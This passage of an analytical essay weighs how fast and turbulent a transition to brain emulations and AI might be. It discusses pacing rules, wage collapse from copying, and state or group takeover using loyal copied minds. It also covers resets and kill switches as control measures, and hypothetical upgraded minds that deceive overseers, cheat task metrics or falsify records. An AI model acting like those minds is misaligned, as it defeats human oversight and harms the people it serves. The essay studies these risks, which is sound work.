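Weak links also offer little protection against misuse. Jones notes that they delay the benefits of AI but may make some of the dangers arrive sooner. Raising output requires improving nearly every link in the chain, whereas someone who wants to do damage only has to break one. A system with superhuman programming skills could help a criminal attack a bank or a laboratory that stores viruses, even if the system couldn't build anything.

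### Slowing down on purpose

Companies and governments can also slow the transition deliberately. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its own model of AI progress to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low (Eli Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

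The effect is so small mainly because the company's other research continues. Its staff can spend the six weeks improving their methods and then start the postponed run with better ones.

Lifland expects a much larger effect from a waiting period, during which a developer may not use a new model to build its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. The group's median forecast is that this rule, if applied throughout a takeoff, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei has proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. The forecasters estimate that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months, generously assuming that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. They stress that all these figures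 are highly uncertain.

A waiting period works because it slows every round of the feedback loop. The same rule would apply naturally to emulations. Take a project that would otherwise double its emulated workforce every seven weeks by making the software more efficient. If each improvement has to wait 60 days before the project can use it to run more researchers, while the existing researchers carry on working, the growth rate λ is the solution of

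λ = g·exp(−λT)

where g is the growth rate without the rule and T is the waiting time. The doubling time rises from about seven weeks to twelve. This slows the project considerably without stopping it, much as the forecasters found for AI. The wait would also be useful for safety tests. An altered mind with a speed-up of 5 would live through ten months in those 60 days, long enough to reveal many kinds of mental breakdown.

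A developer that waits may lose ground to its competitors. In their letter, the employees describe intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone, and ask the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing the whole field. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. He recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate one. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

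Hanson was sceptical about bans on emulation for a related reason. He argued in 2008 that unless governments enforced a ban harshly and worldwide, the wealth on offer would soon create a sprawling black market. This is more convincing for cheap emulations than for the first ones. An emulation that needs 20,000 chips and several megawatts is hard to hide, because inspectors could track chip sales and electricity use. Once better software and hardware let one run on a few machines in a rented office, inspectors would have little chance of finding it. An agreement to slow emulation would therefore be easiest to enforce in the first years, but few people would see a reason to sign it that early.

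## What would make the transition turbulent?

Few people would want to restrict emulation before it threatened their income, and by then it would be hard to restrict. It would threaten their income because emulated workers could be copied. Copying could also set off conflicts between people and emulations, and among emulations.

### What free copying does to wages

In his 1994 Extropy essay *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson imagines an emulated contract lawyer deciding whether to copy herself. Someone offers to pay for a copy. She doesn't much care whether she has copies, so she asks only whether the copy would find its life worth living. The copy could earn a lawyer's wage, so she agrees. If that wage is well above the least she would live on, she agrees even if the copy has to start in debt for its own hardware. She keeps accepting such offers until the wage for contract law falls to her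 minimum.

Even if most emulated lawyers refuse to copy themselves, the few who agree can supply everyone who wants to hire one. The wage falls to roughly the lowest that any capable lawyer among them will accept, and that lawyer's copies make up a large share of the profession. There are more lawyers than before, but many of the original lawyers have lost their work. If no emulation knows a trade, investors can lend one the money to learn it, so wages in that trade fall too, a little later.

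Hanson expects investors to look for capable people with extreme and flexible attitudes to work, since their copies would be the most likely to repay a loan. These copies would soon outnumber the rest, and wages would drift down towards the cost of running a copy. Shulman adds that this cost would itself rise, because every new copy needs hardware. Wages would fall and computer rents would rise until the two were equal.

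The price of hardware determines how suddenly emulations would displace workers. At the 2026 memo's price of $40,000 an hour, an emulated lawyer would be too expensive to replace a human one. If that price halved every two years, it would take about fifteen years to reach the $200 an hour that a senior professional costs, and everyone could see the change coming. With a large hardware overhang, the first working emulation might already be cheaper than a human lawyer. Either way, cheap emulated labour would speed up the takeoff, because researchers would get cheaper too. It would also spread unevenly across trades. Hanson expected programmers to lose their jobs before janitors, because the first emulations would lack good bodies.

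Hanson thought that nearly everyone could still end up better off. Total wealth would grow, so a person who owned shares in the firms that lent to emulations could lose her wage and still get richer, but someone whose only asset was the ability to work would be worse off. Hanson suggested taxing emulations and their copies to compensate the losers, but admitted that political systems often fail to reach such bargains. If they failed here, voters with few assets would have good reason to demand a ban, which would stall the transition in some countries while others continued.

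### When a better copy arrives

In a post on "evicting" emulations, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Shulman asks what happens to emulations once their wages have reached the floor. He imagines a server farm of programmers who are all copies of Alice. A new programming language replaces the one they know, and copies of Bob, who knows the new language, offer to do the work for less money.

Suppose there are a million Alices, each producing $2.00 worth of work an hour and paying $2.00 an hour for hardware. An investor pays for one Bob to study until he is 5% more productive than Alice, then copies him. Each Bob produces $2.10 worth of work an hour, so he can offer the owner of the computers almost that much. An Alice who matches the offer loses nearly ten cents an hour, so $100 in savings lasts her about six weeks. The other Alices run out of money at about the same time, and the 5% difference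 in output is enough for the Bobs to take over the whole server farm.

Human workers rarely face anything like this. A programmer who is 5% less productive than her colleague might earn 5% less, but she can still afford to eat. Alice could also accept lower pay if she earned $40 an hour and her hardware cost $2. Mass eviction therefore begins only after copying has pushed wages close to the cost of hardware. After that, it could happen often, because a fast emulation can finish a year of training in weeks or even hours.

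Shulman doubts that the Alices would accept their fate without resisting. They are a close-knit group of millions with the same interests, and they know what is about to happen. Many other emulations expect the same fate and might join them. In a fight, he argues, numbers, skills and weapons count for more than legal title, so the owners of capital, including ordinary people living on their investments, would probably lose it unless they could reliably make emulations obey.

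Hanson answered that many poor societies had accepted early death and vast inequality without becoming totalitarian, and he listed ways to avoid revolts. Owners could release new versions gradually, so no large group became obsolete at once. They could train copies of the same person in several trades, so some would survive any one change. They could fit the hardware with a remote switch, or select emulations that had stayed peaceful in simulated uprisings. They could also promise each worker retirement in a cheap, slow virtual world.

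Retirement looks like the best of these, because it removes the motive to revolt. If retired Alices took turns on the hardware, each running for one hour in every thousand, a million of them would need as much hardware as a thousand working ones. This would cost about 0.1% of the original rent, plus storage. Firms might be able to afford that even in a market where a 5% disadvantage would hurt them.

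Shulman agreed that such methods could work, but warned that if owners can control emulations well enough for whole populations to accept deletion, a government can use the same control to build a loyal army. Hanson replied that lenders already repossess cars and employers already check work histories, and neither practice has produced a world dictatorship. He is right about staggered releases and retirement, which need no special obedience. But a remote switch and a workforce selected in simulated uprisings are much closer to what a dictator would want.

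### Caplan's objections

In a 2016 Econlib review of *The Age of Em*, the economist Bryan Caplan disputed Hanson's argument that emulations will usually behave as humans do because they are copies of humans. Caplan points out that only a tiny, hand-picked group would be copied in large numbers. He expects owners to choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint, and concludes that these emulations would pose no serious threat to anyone.

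Caplan also asks why owners wouldn't threaten emulations with pain. Hanson had argued that employers in advanced industries hardly ever use such threats, so they probably don't work well. Caplan replies that free workers would quit, so we can't infer anything from ordinary offices about workers who can't leave. Stalin's nuclear scientists feared execution if they failed, and they built the bomb. Harsh treatment would give even initially docile emulations a reason to revolt, so a society that denied them the right to leave would probably be less stable. Hanson had warned in Extropy against treating emulations as property. He thought revolts were rare among people who live and trade together, and more common where one group keeps another apart.

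*The Age of Em* extends this argument to human property. Emulations would rely on the same banks and courts as people, so seizing people's property would endanger their own wealth. Caplan replies that even if each generation of emulations had only a 0.5% chance of seizing everything people own, the chance would be around 40% a year, because emulations would live through millennia in one of our years.

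That figure requires about 100 generations a year. If a generation lasts 25 subjective years, a speed-up of 1,000 gives 40 generations a year and an annual risk of 18%. A speed-up of 5 gives one generation every five years and an annual risk of 0.1%. The 0.5% risk per generation is invented, and seizing land and power stations takes physical force, which faster thinking doesn't speed up. Still, the calculation exposes a weakness in arguments from history, since a peace that lasts for many generations may be much less reassuring when each generation takes nine days instead of 25 years.

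### Copies that work as one

Docile emulations would be less likely to revolt, but they could make it easier for one group to gain control. Shulman argued in 2010 that competition would favour what he called superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Emulating people who already hold certain beliefs might be enough to produce one. In a survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Someone who believes this might regard being deleted as no worse than forgetting an evening, as long as another copy survives.

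Such a group would readily use the short-lived, well-rested copies that Shulman thought might multiply output severalfold. That advantage would be overwhelming in a market where 5% is enough to displace a million workers. The group could also avoid value drift (unintended change in what a mind wants) by regularly replacing its members with fresh copies of the same saved state. Other emulations with a valuable new skill might copy themselves until wages collapsed, but a superorganism's members could agree to limit their numbers, keep the profits and spend them on research.

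In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson grants that shared values help but doubts that they help enough to outweigh the drawbacks. Families and small teams are often loyal, but nations are much less so, which suggests that loyalty gets harder to maintain as a group grows. Copies in different jobs have to adapt to those jobs, and there may be no way to merge what they have learned. A group that keeps returning to one saved mind therefore gives up much of its ability to innovate. Hanson adds that property, contracts and trade already provide most of the gains Shulman described. An emulation could agree before its creation to stop when it can no longer pay for hardware, and it could keep that agreement without loving its employer.

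Hanson's objection is strongest for work that takes months to learn and weakest for guards and inspectors, who apply the same rules every day. Superorganisms therefore seem more likely to run a police force than an economy. That would still be dangerous, because a dictatorship mainly needs a perfectly loyal police force.

### A state built from loyal copies

Two years earlier, in his exchange with Hanson, Shulman had described how a government might use such loyalty. In his scenario, the government develops emulation in a secret project and scans only skilled people it trusts. It tests copies of them to destruction to measure their loyalty, then fills the country's server farms with copies of those that pass. Some control military robots and watch the population, so a rebellion can't succeed. An attack from abroad would mean nuclear war, as it would today. The rest do research at enormous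 speed, and when they are ready, the state disarms everyone else. A company could attempt something similar by copying a few people who share an ideology.

Hanson thought the plan would fail for ordinary human reasons. Projects leak information, and a firm that wants profits will scan sane, highly paid people, who are unlikely to be fanatics. Even people who start with the same loyalties fall out, as when twins fight or ideologues split into factions. Changing human nature enough to prevent this would take time.

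Shulman answered each point. Militaries have kept many secrets for long periods when the people involved believed in the cause. The Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union because some of its scientists sympathised with communism, but it kept its secrets from the Nazis much better. He also thought a chief executive who foresaw the collapse of the economic system would care little about profits. The copies would know that uncontrolled competition would follow if their alliance broke up, so they would have a strong reason to stay together.

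Hanson's point about factions applies mainly to copies that have lived apart for years. Guards who restart from the same saved state every week have little time to develop disagreements. The researchers are the weak point in Shulman's plan because they have to keep what they learn and so will grow apart.

The plan also needs a lead large enough to matter, which depends partly on how fast an emulation economy grows. If it doubles every month, as Hanson forecast, a country with a six-month lead is 64 times as productive as a rival that started at the same level. Caplan calls that growth rate Hanson's "single craziest claim" and cites hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning to natural resources. He would be amazed if emulations even doubled today's growth rate. At twice today's rate, the economy would double in about seven and a half years, and a six-month lead would be worth about 5%. If Caplan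 is right, a country could not win by outproducing the rest. It would need a decisive lead in software or weapons, which can come from a small part of the economy.

A successful takeover would first speed up the takeoff, because the state would spend everything it could on research. The winner would then set the pace and could stop altogether. To everyone outside, nothing would seem to happen for a long time, and then they would suddenly lose power.

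### Stolen computers and stolen minds

All these arrangements assume that people who own computers can keep control of them. Eckersley and Sandberg argue that much of the danger of emulation depends on whether this is true. They consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in computing power, but more likely to destabilise relations between countries if computing power is easy to steal.

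Today, a thief who takes over someone's computers can use them to send spam or mine cryptocurrency. With emulations, the thief can use them to run copies of a skilled hacker. Those copies look for weaknesses in other machines and run more copies on every machine they capture. As in an epidemic, the stolen workforce grows if each captured machine leads to more than one further capture before its owner recovers it, and dies out if it leads to fewer. Defenders can copy their best security engineers too, so the outcome depends on whether attack or defence benefits more from extra labour.

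Thieves might also steal the emulations themselves. Hanson warned in 1994 that a person who lost one copy to pirates might end up with millions of enslaved copies, and he expected emulations to be "somewhat paranoid about security". The first ones would be difficult to steal over a network, because copying 3.5 petabytes, the 2026 memo's estimate of an emulation's size, through a ten-gigabit connection would take about a month, and somebody would probably notice. A thief inside the building could carry off the storage instead. Better compression and faster connections would make theft easier just as emulations became cheap enough for a thief to run.

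Theft of emulated minds would narrow the gap between the leader and its rivals, but it would also discourage investment, since few people will pay for a mind that others can copy for free. The transition would then probably be irregular, with the technology spreading in sudden leaks and its owners responding by disconnecting their computers from the network.

Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively recommend developing emulation in the open, with free software. They think openness makes emulation safer if defenders can secure the computers that run it. If those computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure, openness may instead increase the danger by giving every thief a working program.

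### Races between states

A government that fears theft or conquest has a reason to hurry. Miller's 2008 post describes a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which both would prefer that everyone slow down and make emulation safe, but each gains by rushing whatever the other does.

Hanson replied in "Total Tech Wars" that any important technology looks like this to people who expect a war, and that once enough people believe they are in a total war, they are in one. He thought governments tend to exaggerate the advantage of being first, and mentioned a "vast graveyard" of wasteful projects they had started to win technological races.

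An invented example shows where the two disagree. Suppose two equal states can each be careful or hasty. If both are careful, there is a 5% chance of a disaster that leaves them both with nothing. If only one is hasty, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%, but the risk of disaster rises to 15%. If both are hasty, their chances are equal again and the risk is 30%. Winning is worth 100 points. The table gives a state's average result when coming second is worth 0 points and when it is worth 80.

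| This state's choice | The other state's choice | Second place worth 0 | Second place worth 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 47.5 | 85.5 |
| Hasty | Careful | 68 | 81.6 |
| Careful | Hasty | 17 | 71.4 |
| Hasty | Hasty | 35 | 63 |

When second place is worth nothing, each side does better by hurrying, whatever the other does, as Miller feared. With these odds, caution becomes the better choice, whatever the other side does, once second place is worth about 67. A state that expects to trade with the winner therefore has good reason to be careful, but one that expects the winner to disarm or destroy it has good reason to hurry.

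Yudkowsky argued that expectations aren't the only factor. In some fields, the leader can't pull far ahead even if nobody shares anything. In others, the leader will dominate unless competitors share their discoveries, and he agreed that in these fields fear of a race can create one. But he thought AI belonged to a third kind, in which a single discovery can put one group too far ahead for others to catch up, regardless of earlier cooperation. Hanson wanted a much better argument before he would accept that AI was so unusual. He conceded that a group could gain enormous wealth if it made the last breakthrough in brain modelling when computers were already cheap. Such a large hardware overhang makes Miller's fears more realistic.

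Shulman worried that a superorganism might accept losses in such a contest that self-interested people never would. Suppose a surprise attack would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attackers. A superorganism might still attack, because it could restore the lost copies on new hardware. Replacing nine-tenths of its hardware would take 3.3 doublings. That is less than four months if hardware doubles every month, but more than six years if it doubles every two years, and any third country could overtake the attacker in that time. Deterrence would therefore fail most easily in the fast-growing economy that Hanson forecast.

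Loyal copies could also make treaties easier to enforce. Shulman proposed joint inspection teams with members from each side, who would search everywhere for violations and then return to an earlier saved state, forgetting any secrets they had seen. They could send only short, public messages, which would make spying difficult. Human inspectors can't erase their memories, so this might allow much more intrusive inspections than any state accepts now.

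Races would speed up the takeoff at first, because governments would pay for research that private investors wouldn't. If a race led to sabotage or war, the destruction of data centres and chip factories could set the takeoff back by years.

### Institutions at human speed

Even without war, fast minds could produce work more quickly than human institutions could judge it. Something like this is already happening in theoretical computer science, where much of the important work appears at conferences and a committee of researchers chooses the papers. STOC, a leading conference, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. According to its *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions for 2027, or perhaps many more if it did nothing. Even after it changed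 its rules, STOC's public list has 1,665 papers.

If three of the committee's 99 members read each paper, each member's share rises from about 24 papers to 50. Bad papers are only part of the problem, because a committee can reject them quickly but has to read good ones carefully. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, writes that papers produced almost entirely by AI, and as good as those at the major conferences, are becoming more common.

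An institution in this position can recruit more judges, examine each case less thoroughly, limit the number of cases or use machines to help. STOC chose the last two options. Its rules allow each author to submit at most five papers and require authors to put their names to them and provide a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the work. Reviewers may use AI, but people remain responsible for every decision. Watching the videos alone would take one person at least 555 hours.

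Emulations would break some of these rules. A limit of five papers per author works only if people can count authors, but an emulated scientist could make a thousand copies of herself, each with a claim to be a separate person. STOC requires every author to be human, which would either exclude the copies or start an argument about what "human" means. "One man, one vote" has the same weakness, as Hanson pointed out in 1994, because the owner of a large server farm could create a majority of voters overnight.

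The speed of emulated minds would add to the strain. STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, took submissions until 2 November 2026 and will announce its decisions on 1 February 2027. That wait would feel like 15 months to an emulated researcher running at 5 times human speed, and about 250 years to one running at 1,000 times. Few would wait that long for a decision on work they had already moved on from. Most would publish without review or set up their own conferences with emulated reviewers, whose decisions no human could check in time.

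Courts and regulators are harder to avoid because they control land, electricity and the use of force. Anything that needed their approval would move at human speed, while everything else moved faster. Suppose a court takes two years to decide who owns the earnings of a copied mind. In that time, emulations running at five times human speed would have spent ten subjective years making loans and contracts on the assumption that the copy owns its earnings. If the court then ruled for the person who was scanned, all those agreements would become invalid at once.

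## Would a slower or more turbulent transition be safer?

If a court took two years to rule on copied minds, the delay would do much less damage in a transition that lasted twenty years than in one that lasted two. But whether a slower transition would be safer is a separate question from whether a more turbulent one would be, because a slow transition can include sudden jumps and a fast one can be smooth.

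### What extra time is worth

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) imagines all the scientific and political changes of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that if America had had to decide within 24 hours, its course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". Because people would not think any faster, the decade would feel to them like an ordinary century of new technology in which they were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

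A slower transition also leaves more time to find faults that develop slowly. Suppose an upgrade to an emulated mind damages its judgement after five years of experience. If the mind runs at five times human speed, the damage appears after one calendar year. In an eight-month takeoff, millions of copies could be running power stations and server farms before anyone noticed the problem. In a ten-year takeoff, engineers would probably find it while few people depended on the upgrade.

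Waiting also has a downside, because people die in the meantime. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, weighs this downside only for people alive today. He assumes that they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 years with it, because of better medicine. If the only choices were to launch now or never, launching would raise their life expectancy unless the chance of killing everyone was above 97%.

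If safety work steadily reduces the risk, it can pay to wait. With Bostrom's figures, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and k is the rate at which the risk shrinks.

| Yearly cut in the risk | Risk at which waiting stops paying | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
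|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 4 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 20 months |

Waiting longest makes sense when safety work progresses at a moderate rate. If the work achieves almost nothing, people die during the delay for no benefit, and if it succeeds very quickly, a short delay is enough.

Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, calls the paper an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. The result depends heavily on whose interests count. In the second row of the table, a 19% chance that everyone dies is acceptable under Bostrom's method. Someone who also cares about people who could live in later centuries would accept far less risk. Bostrom showed in 2003 that, on that view, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely.

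The paper's account of when safety work goes fastest is useful whichever view is right. Until a dangerous system exists, researchers can study only its predecessors. Once they have it, Bostrom expects several weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, then about a year of fast progress, then diminishing returns. He therefore often favours reaching the capability quickly and pausing before wide use.

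The same reasoning applies to emulation. Ten more years before the first emulation would give legislators time to debate, but nobody could test an upgrade without an emulation to test it on. A year between the first working emulation and the first million copies would probably improve safety more than several extra years beforehand.

### More time for rivals

A slower transition also gives competitors time to catch up. Suppose one project starts its takeoff a year before another and both move at the same pace. If a takeoff lasts six months, the leader reaches superintelligence before its rival has begun. If it lasts ten years, the rival is nine-tenths of the way there when the leader finishes, and several other groups may be close behind.

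According to the reading group's *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thinks a slower takeoff may allow better control but also makes a multipolar outcome, in which several independent powers have advanced minds, more likely. In his book, he treats this as a serious drawback, and he expects such an outcome to be harder to steer. One reason is that safety then depends on every group instead of one. If ten groups each have an independent 5% chance of making a catastrophic mistake, the chance that at least one does is about 40%.

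Competition can make those chances worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how countries that take shortcuts on safety grow faster and gain influence, and how more careful countries lower their own standards to keep up. The same applies to ethics, since a country that protects digital minds from harmful experiments may fall behind one that doesn't.

But a single leader is safe only if it is competent and well-intentioned, and if it isn't, nobody else can correct it. Groups that develop at similar speeds can also learn from one another's accidents, so their risks are not fully independent. A slow transition therefore looks better to someone who mainly fears technical mistakes or dictatorship, and worse to someone who mainly fears uncontrolled competition. A binding agreement on safety standards would remove much of the danger from competition, and a slow transition leaves more time to negotiate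 one.

### Five years of thought in one

Calendar time can be a poor measure of how long people have to solve safety problems. If the safety researchers are emulations running at five times human speed, a one-year transition gives them five years of thought. The speed-up gives no extra time for experiments on the outside world or for public debate. The table shows how many years of human-speed work each kind of activity would get.

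| Activity | One year, speed-up of 5 | One year, speed-up of 1,000 | Ten years at human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure theory | 5 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Research that is 90% thinking | 3.6 | 9.9 | 10 |
| Research that is 50% thinking | 1.7 | 2.0 | 10 |
| Public debate and legislation | 1 | 1 | 10 |

At a speed-up of 1,000, a one-year transition gives most desk-based research about as much effective time as a ten-year transition at human speed, but voters and parliaments still have only one year.

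The engineers who design upgrades run faster as well, so safety work can fall behind even as it speeds up. Suppose that, at human speed, designing an upgrade takes six months, and checking it takes three months of thought plus one month of watching how the altered minds treat ordinary people. The checks finish before the next design is ready. At a speed-up of 5, a design takes about 5 weeks and the checks take 7, because the month of observation doesn't shrink. At a speed-up of 1,000, a design takes about four and a half hours but still needs a month of observation, so developers would have to wait for the checks or skip them.

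Anna Salamon, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a more hopeful argument about speed in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman. She notes that America was four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear bomb. If the leader in a similar race had emulations running a thousand times faster than people, a four-year lead would give them 4,000 subjective years to design safety measures. Even a fivefold speed-up would give them 20.

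Salamon adds that computers would improve more slowly from a fast emulation's point of view. If chip prices halve every two years, emulated researchers running at five times human speed would experience ten years of their own time between halvings, so they would have longer to understand AI programs at each level of computing power. This advantage would shrink if emulated engineers made chips improve faster.

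Both advantages depend on the leader using its time to work on safety. A project that feared losing its lead might instead spend most of the 20 years making its emulations more capable.

### Do accidents and stalls make people safer?

Turbulence could help by alerting people to danger while there is still time to act. The podcaster Robert Wiblin summarises one guest's argument that, if progress is gradual, more capable systems will make the dangers of superintelligence visible. In the guest's view, today's sceptics about an international agreement on superintelligence assume that those dangers will stay abstract.

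Gradual progress might also make the transition less safe. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that if every advance is modest, people may never agree that something serious is happening. A small disaster is harder to overlook. If ten thousand copies of an upgraded emulated accountant began falsifying records in the same week, every firm that used emulations would hear about it.

Warnings sometimes change policy. Within a year of the Cuban Missile Crisis, the American and Soviet governments had set up a direct communications link and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. The crisis made some precautions politically possible, but the rivalry that caused it continued, and both countries kept building weapons for decades.

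An accident is a useful warning only if it is small enough to survive, has a clear cause, and resembles the larger danger. Firms that discovered falsified accounts might tighten their audits but learn little about a copy that behaved perfectly until it controlled a power grid. There may also be false alarms. Bostrom points out that if people call for a pause and no catastrophe follows, the public may take later warnings less seriously.

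An easier way to get the benefit of an alarm is to agree on one in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest choosing a trigger point to mark the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. For emulation, the trigger might be the first month in which copying an engineer costs less than hiring one.

War and sabotage are much worse ways to learn, since a government under attack has little patience for safety tests. Stalls carry a risk too, because Bostrom warns that a pause can end in a jump if hardware and algorithms keep improving in the meantime. Suppose a government bans the copying of emulations for six years. Chip prices halve every two years, and researchers elsewhere double the software's efficiency every year. When the ban ends, the same budget can run 512 times as many emulations. Firms would otherwise have reached that number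 through nine doublings, one every eight months, and people would have had time to adjust after each. Instead, all nine arrive almost at once, and nobody has experience of living with smaller numbers of emulations.

The guest on Wiblin's podcast prefers a moratorium to a pause for a related reason. A pause ends automatically, whereas a moratorium stays in place until a society decides to lift it. The society could then lift a ban on copying in steps, doubling the permitted number of emulations every eight months.

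At the same average speed, a smooth transition is probably safer than a turbulent one, because people can usually adapt to a series of moderate changes more easily than to the same changes all at once. The main exception is an accident that does little harm but is alarming enough to change policy, and nobody can count on that happening.

### When upgrades change what a mind wants

Many people find emulation attractive because an emulated person would start with human values. Zanichelli and colleagues report a hope that AI built like a human brain would be easier to align with human values. The 2024 review *NeuroAI for AI Safety* adds that people already have long experience predicting how other humans behave. Daniel Eth suggested in 2017 that emulation was probably the best path to safe human-level AI, especially if engineers emulated unusually moral people.

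Even an unaltered emulation might disappoint these hopes. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), which describes Eth's proposal, warns that an emulated brain may behave less morally than the original because its environment and abilities are so different. A person who has always been kind may never have had the chance to make a million copies of herself or take over a bank. The first volunteers may also be unusually willing to take risks, since the scan destroys the brain. *Superintelligence 27* lists two more doubts from Bostrom's book: humans are often not very nice, and copying someone's values accurately might need a more detailed emulation than copying their ability to work.

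Upgrading makes the problem worse, because selecting minds for ability can also change their motives. Suppose engineers alter 1,000 copies of an emulation at random and keep the one that gets the most work done. On average, its output will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. If output has a correlation of 0.2 with an unmeasured trait, such as indifference to other people, the selected copy will also be about 0.65 standard deviations more indifferent than the average altered copy, which is too small a difference to notice reliably in a single mind. But if the engineers repeat the process ten times and the changes add up, the total shift is about 6.5 standard deviations, probably well outside anything they would have accepted at the start.

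The correlation of 0.2 is invented, and the real one could be negative if the most productive copies are more conscientious. But some tests clearly favour bad motives. For example, if engineers measure output by how many tasks are marked as finished, a copy willing to cheat has an advantage.

Value drift could also spread through competition. Shulman considers a market where anyone who falls slightly behind can no longer pay for hardware. If an alteration raises productivity but also the risk of insanity or changed values, competitors may have to adopt it or disappear. He thinks this could eventually produce a population that earlier humans and emulations would both consider worthless. A slower transition gives people more time to detect drift, but it also gives competition more time to spread it. Slowing the transition therefore protects much better when someone can forbid harmful upgrades.

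### Going back to a saved copy

Shulman's remedy, which he also proposed for superorganisms, is to regularly replace working copies with fresh ones from a saved state. Engineers would first choose a state they could trust by giving copies of it psychological tests, placing them in staged situations and inspecting the software directly.

Regular replacement deals fairly well with drift caused by experience, though the copies forget what they have learned. Suppose each copy works for four weeks and spends the first week reading its predecessor's notes. The group loses a quarter of its working time, plus any skills the copies can't write down. Shulman suggests saving a new state after the emulation learns something important, but every new state needs testing because its values may have changed along with its knowledge.

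In his reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson doubted that this testing would be cheap. He questioned whether anyone could separate a mind's values from the rest of it, and thought finding and removing differences in values might be quite expensive. He also expected that making minds more loyal would make them worse in some other way, perhaps less mentally agile.

Resetting minds to a saved version works even less well for upgrades. If an upgrade changes a mind's motives before engineers save it, every reset restores the changed motives. A million copies will share the same flaw and may all act on it in the same circumstances. Engineers could return to the pre-upgrade version, but they would lose the added ability, and a competitor might not give up its own upgrade.

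Saved originals could still help as judges. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that people could preserve whole emulated minds and ask them about future choices. An original could also question her upgraded descendants and report anything alarming. She would probably notice if they had become cruel, but an upgraded mind that wanted to deceive her would know exactly how she thinks and might be much more intelligent. The method is therefore most reliable for small upgrades, with each version checking the next.

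Resetting an emulation may also be morally wrong. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines a company that builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Whenever she makes a choice the company dislikes, it erases her memories, adjusts her settings and tests her again. If Emma is conscious, this safety procedure may seriously harm her.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest considering a right for digital people to leave certain conditions permanently, with a ban on reloading copies that have objected. Such a law would prevent some of the worst abuses, but it would also stop a company from resetting an emulation that had turned against it and refused to cooperate. The company would need another way to keep the emulation from doing harm, such as limiting its access to the outside world.

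Resets could also make political power permanent. Shulman notes that a government could assign a loyal copy to watch each resident and use these copies to enforce either a liberal constitution or an "appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Unlike officials in a human dictatorship, officials who restart from the same saved state don't grow old or change their minds.

### Should emulation come before AI?

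Since before the recent advances in AI, researchers have debated whether it would be safer to develop emulations first and let emulated researchers build superintelligent AI.

Salamon does not expect a world of emulations to last, because if human researchers can design human-level AI, emulated ones can do it faster. She expects the world to end up in one of four lasting conditions: extinction, totalitarianism, an uncontrolled intelligence explosion or a controlled one. She thinks that going through a period of emulation first would probably improve the chances of a good outcome.

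Her reasons include the longer lead time and that computers would improve more slowly from an emulation's point of view. She also argues that because emulations would be roughly human, people could prepare much of the safety system before the technology arrived. Developers could test an emulation repeatedly from the same starting point and give it a narrow role in a carefully designed organisation. Emulations might live indefinitely and would already have seen radical change, so they might take distant risks more seriously than people do.

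Salamon was most uncertain about whether anyone could make emulation come first. Better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience would bring it closer, but they would also speed up AI modelled on the brain. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* reports that a recent workshop rated emulation as potentially the most impactful way for neuroscience to improve AI safety, but also the least feasible. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, some respondents expected other digital minds first because they thought emulation would come in the distant future or only after human-level AI.

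#### Two transitions instead of one

Bostrom's main concern is that the world would have to survive two transitions, from people to emulations and then from emulations to AI. *Superintelligence 27* gives his reasons for expecting the second transition to be easier than going directly to AI. Emulations would already be fast and numerous, so the new AI would have less of an advantage over them. The group with the best emulations might also have a long enough lead to build AI without rushing. If the emulations were smarter than people, they might better understand the problem of controlling AI.

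An example shows how much easier the second transition has to be. Suppose going directly to AI has a 30% risk of catastrophe, and the transition to emulations has a 10% risk. Emulation first is then safer only if the later transition to AI has a risk below

(0.30 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 22%

Emulated researchers would have to reduce the risk from AI by about a quarter just to make up for the danger of creating them. If they halved it from 30% to 15%, the total risk would be 23.5%, a moderate improvement.

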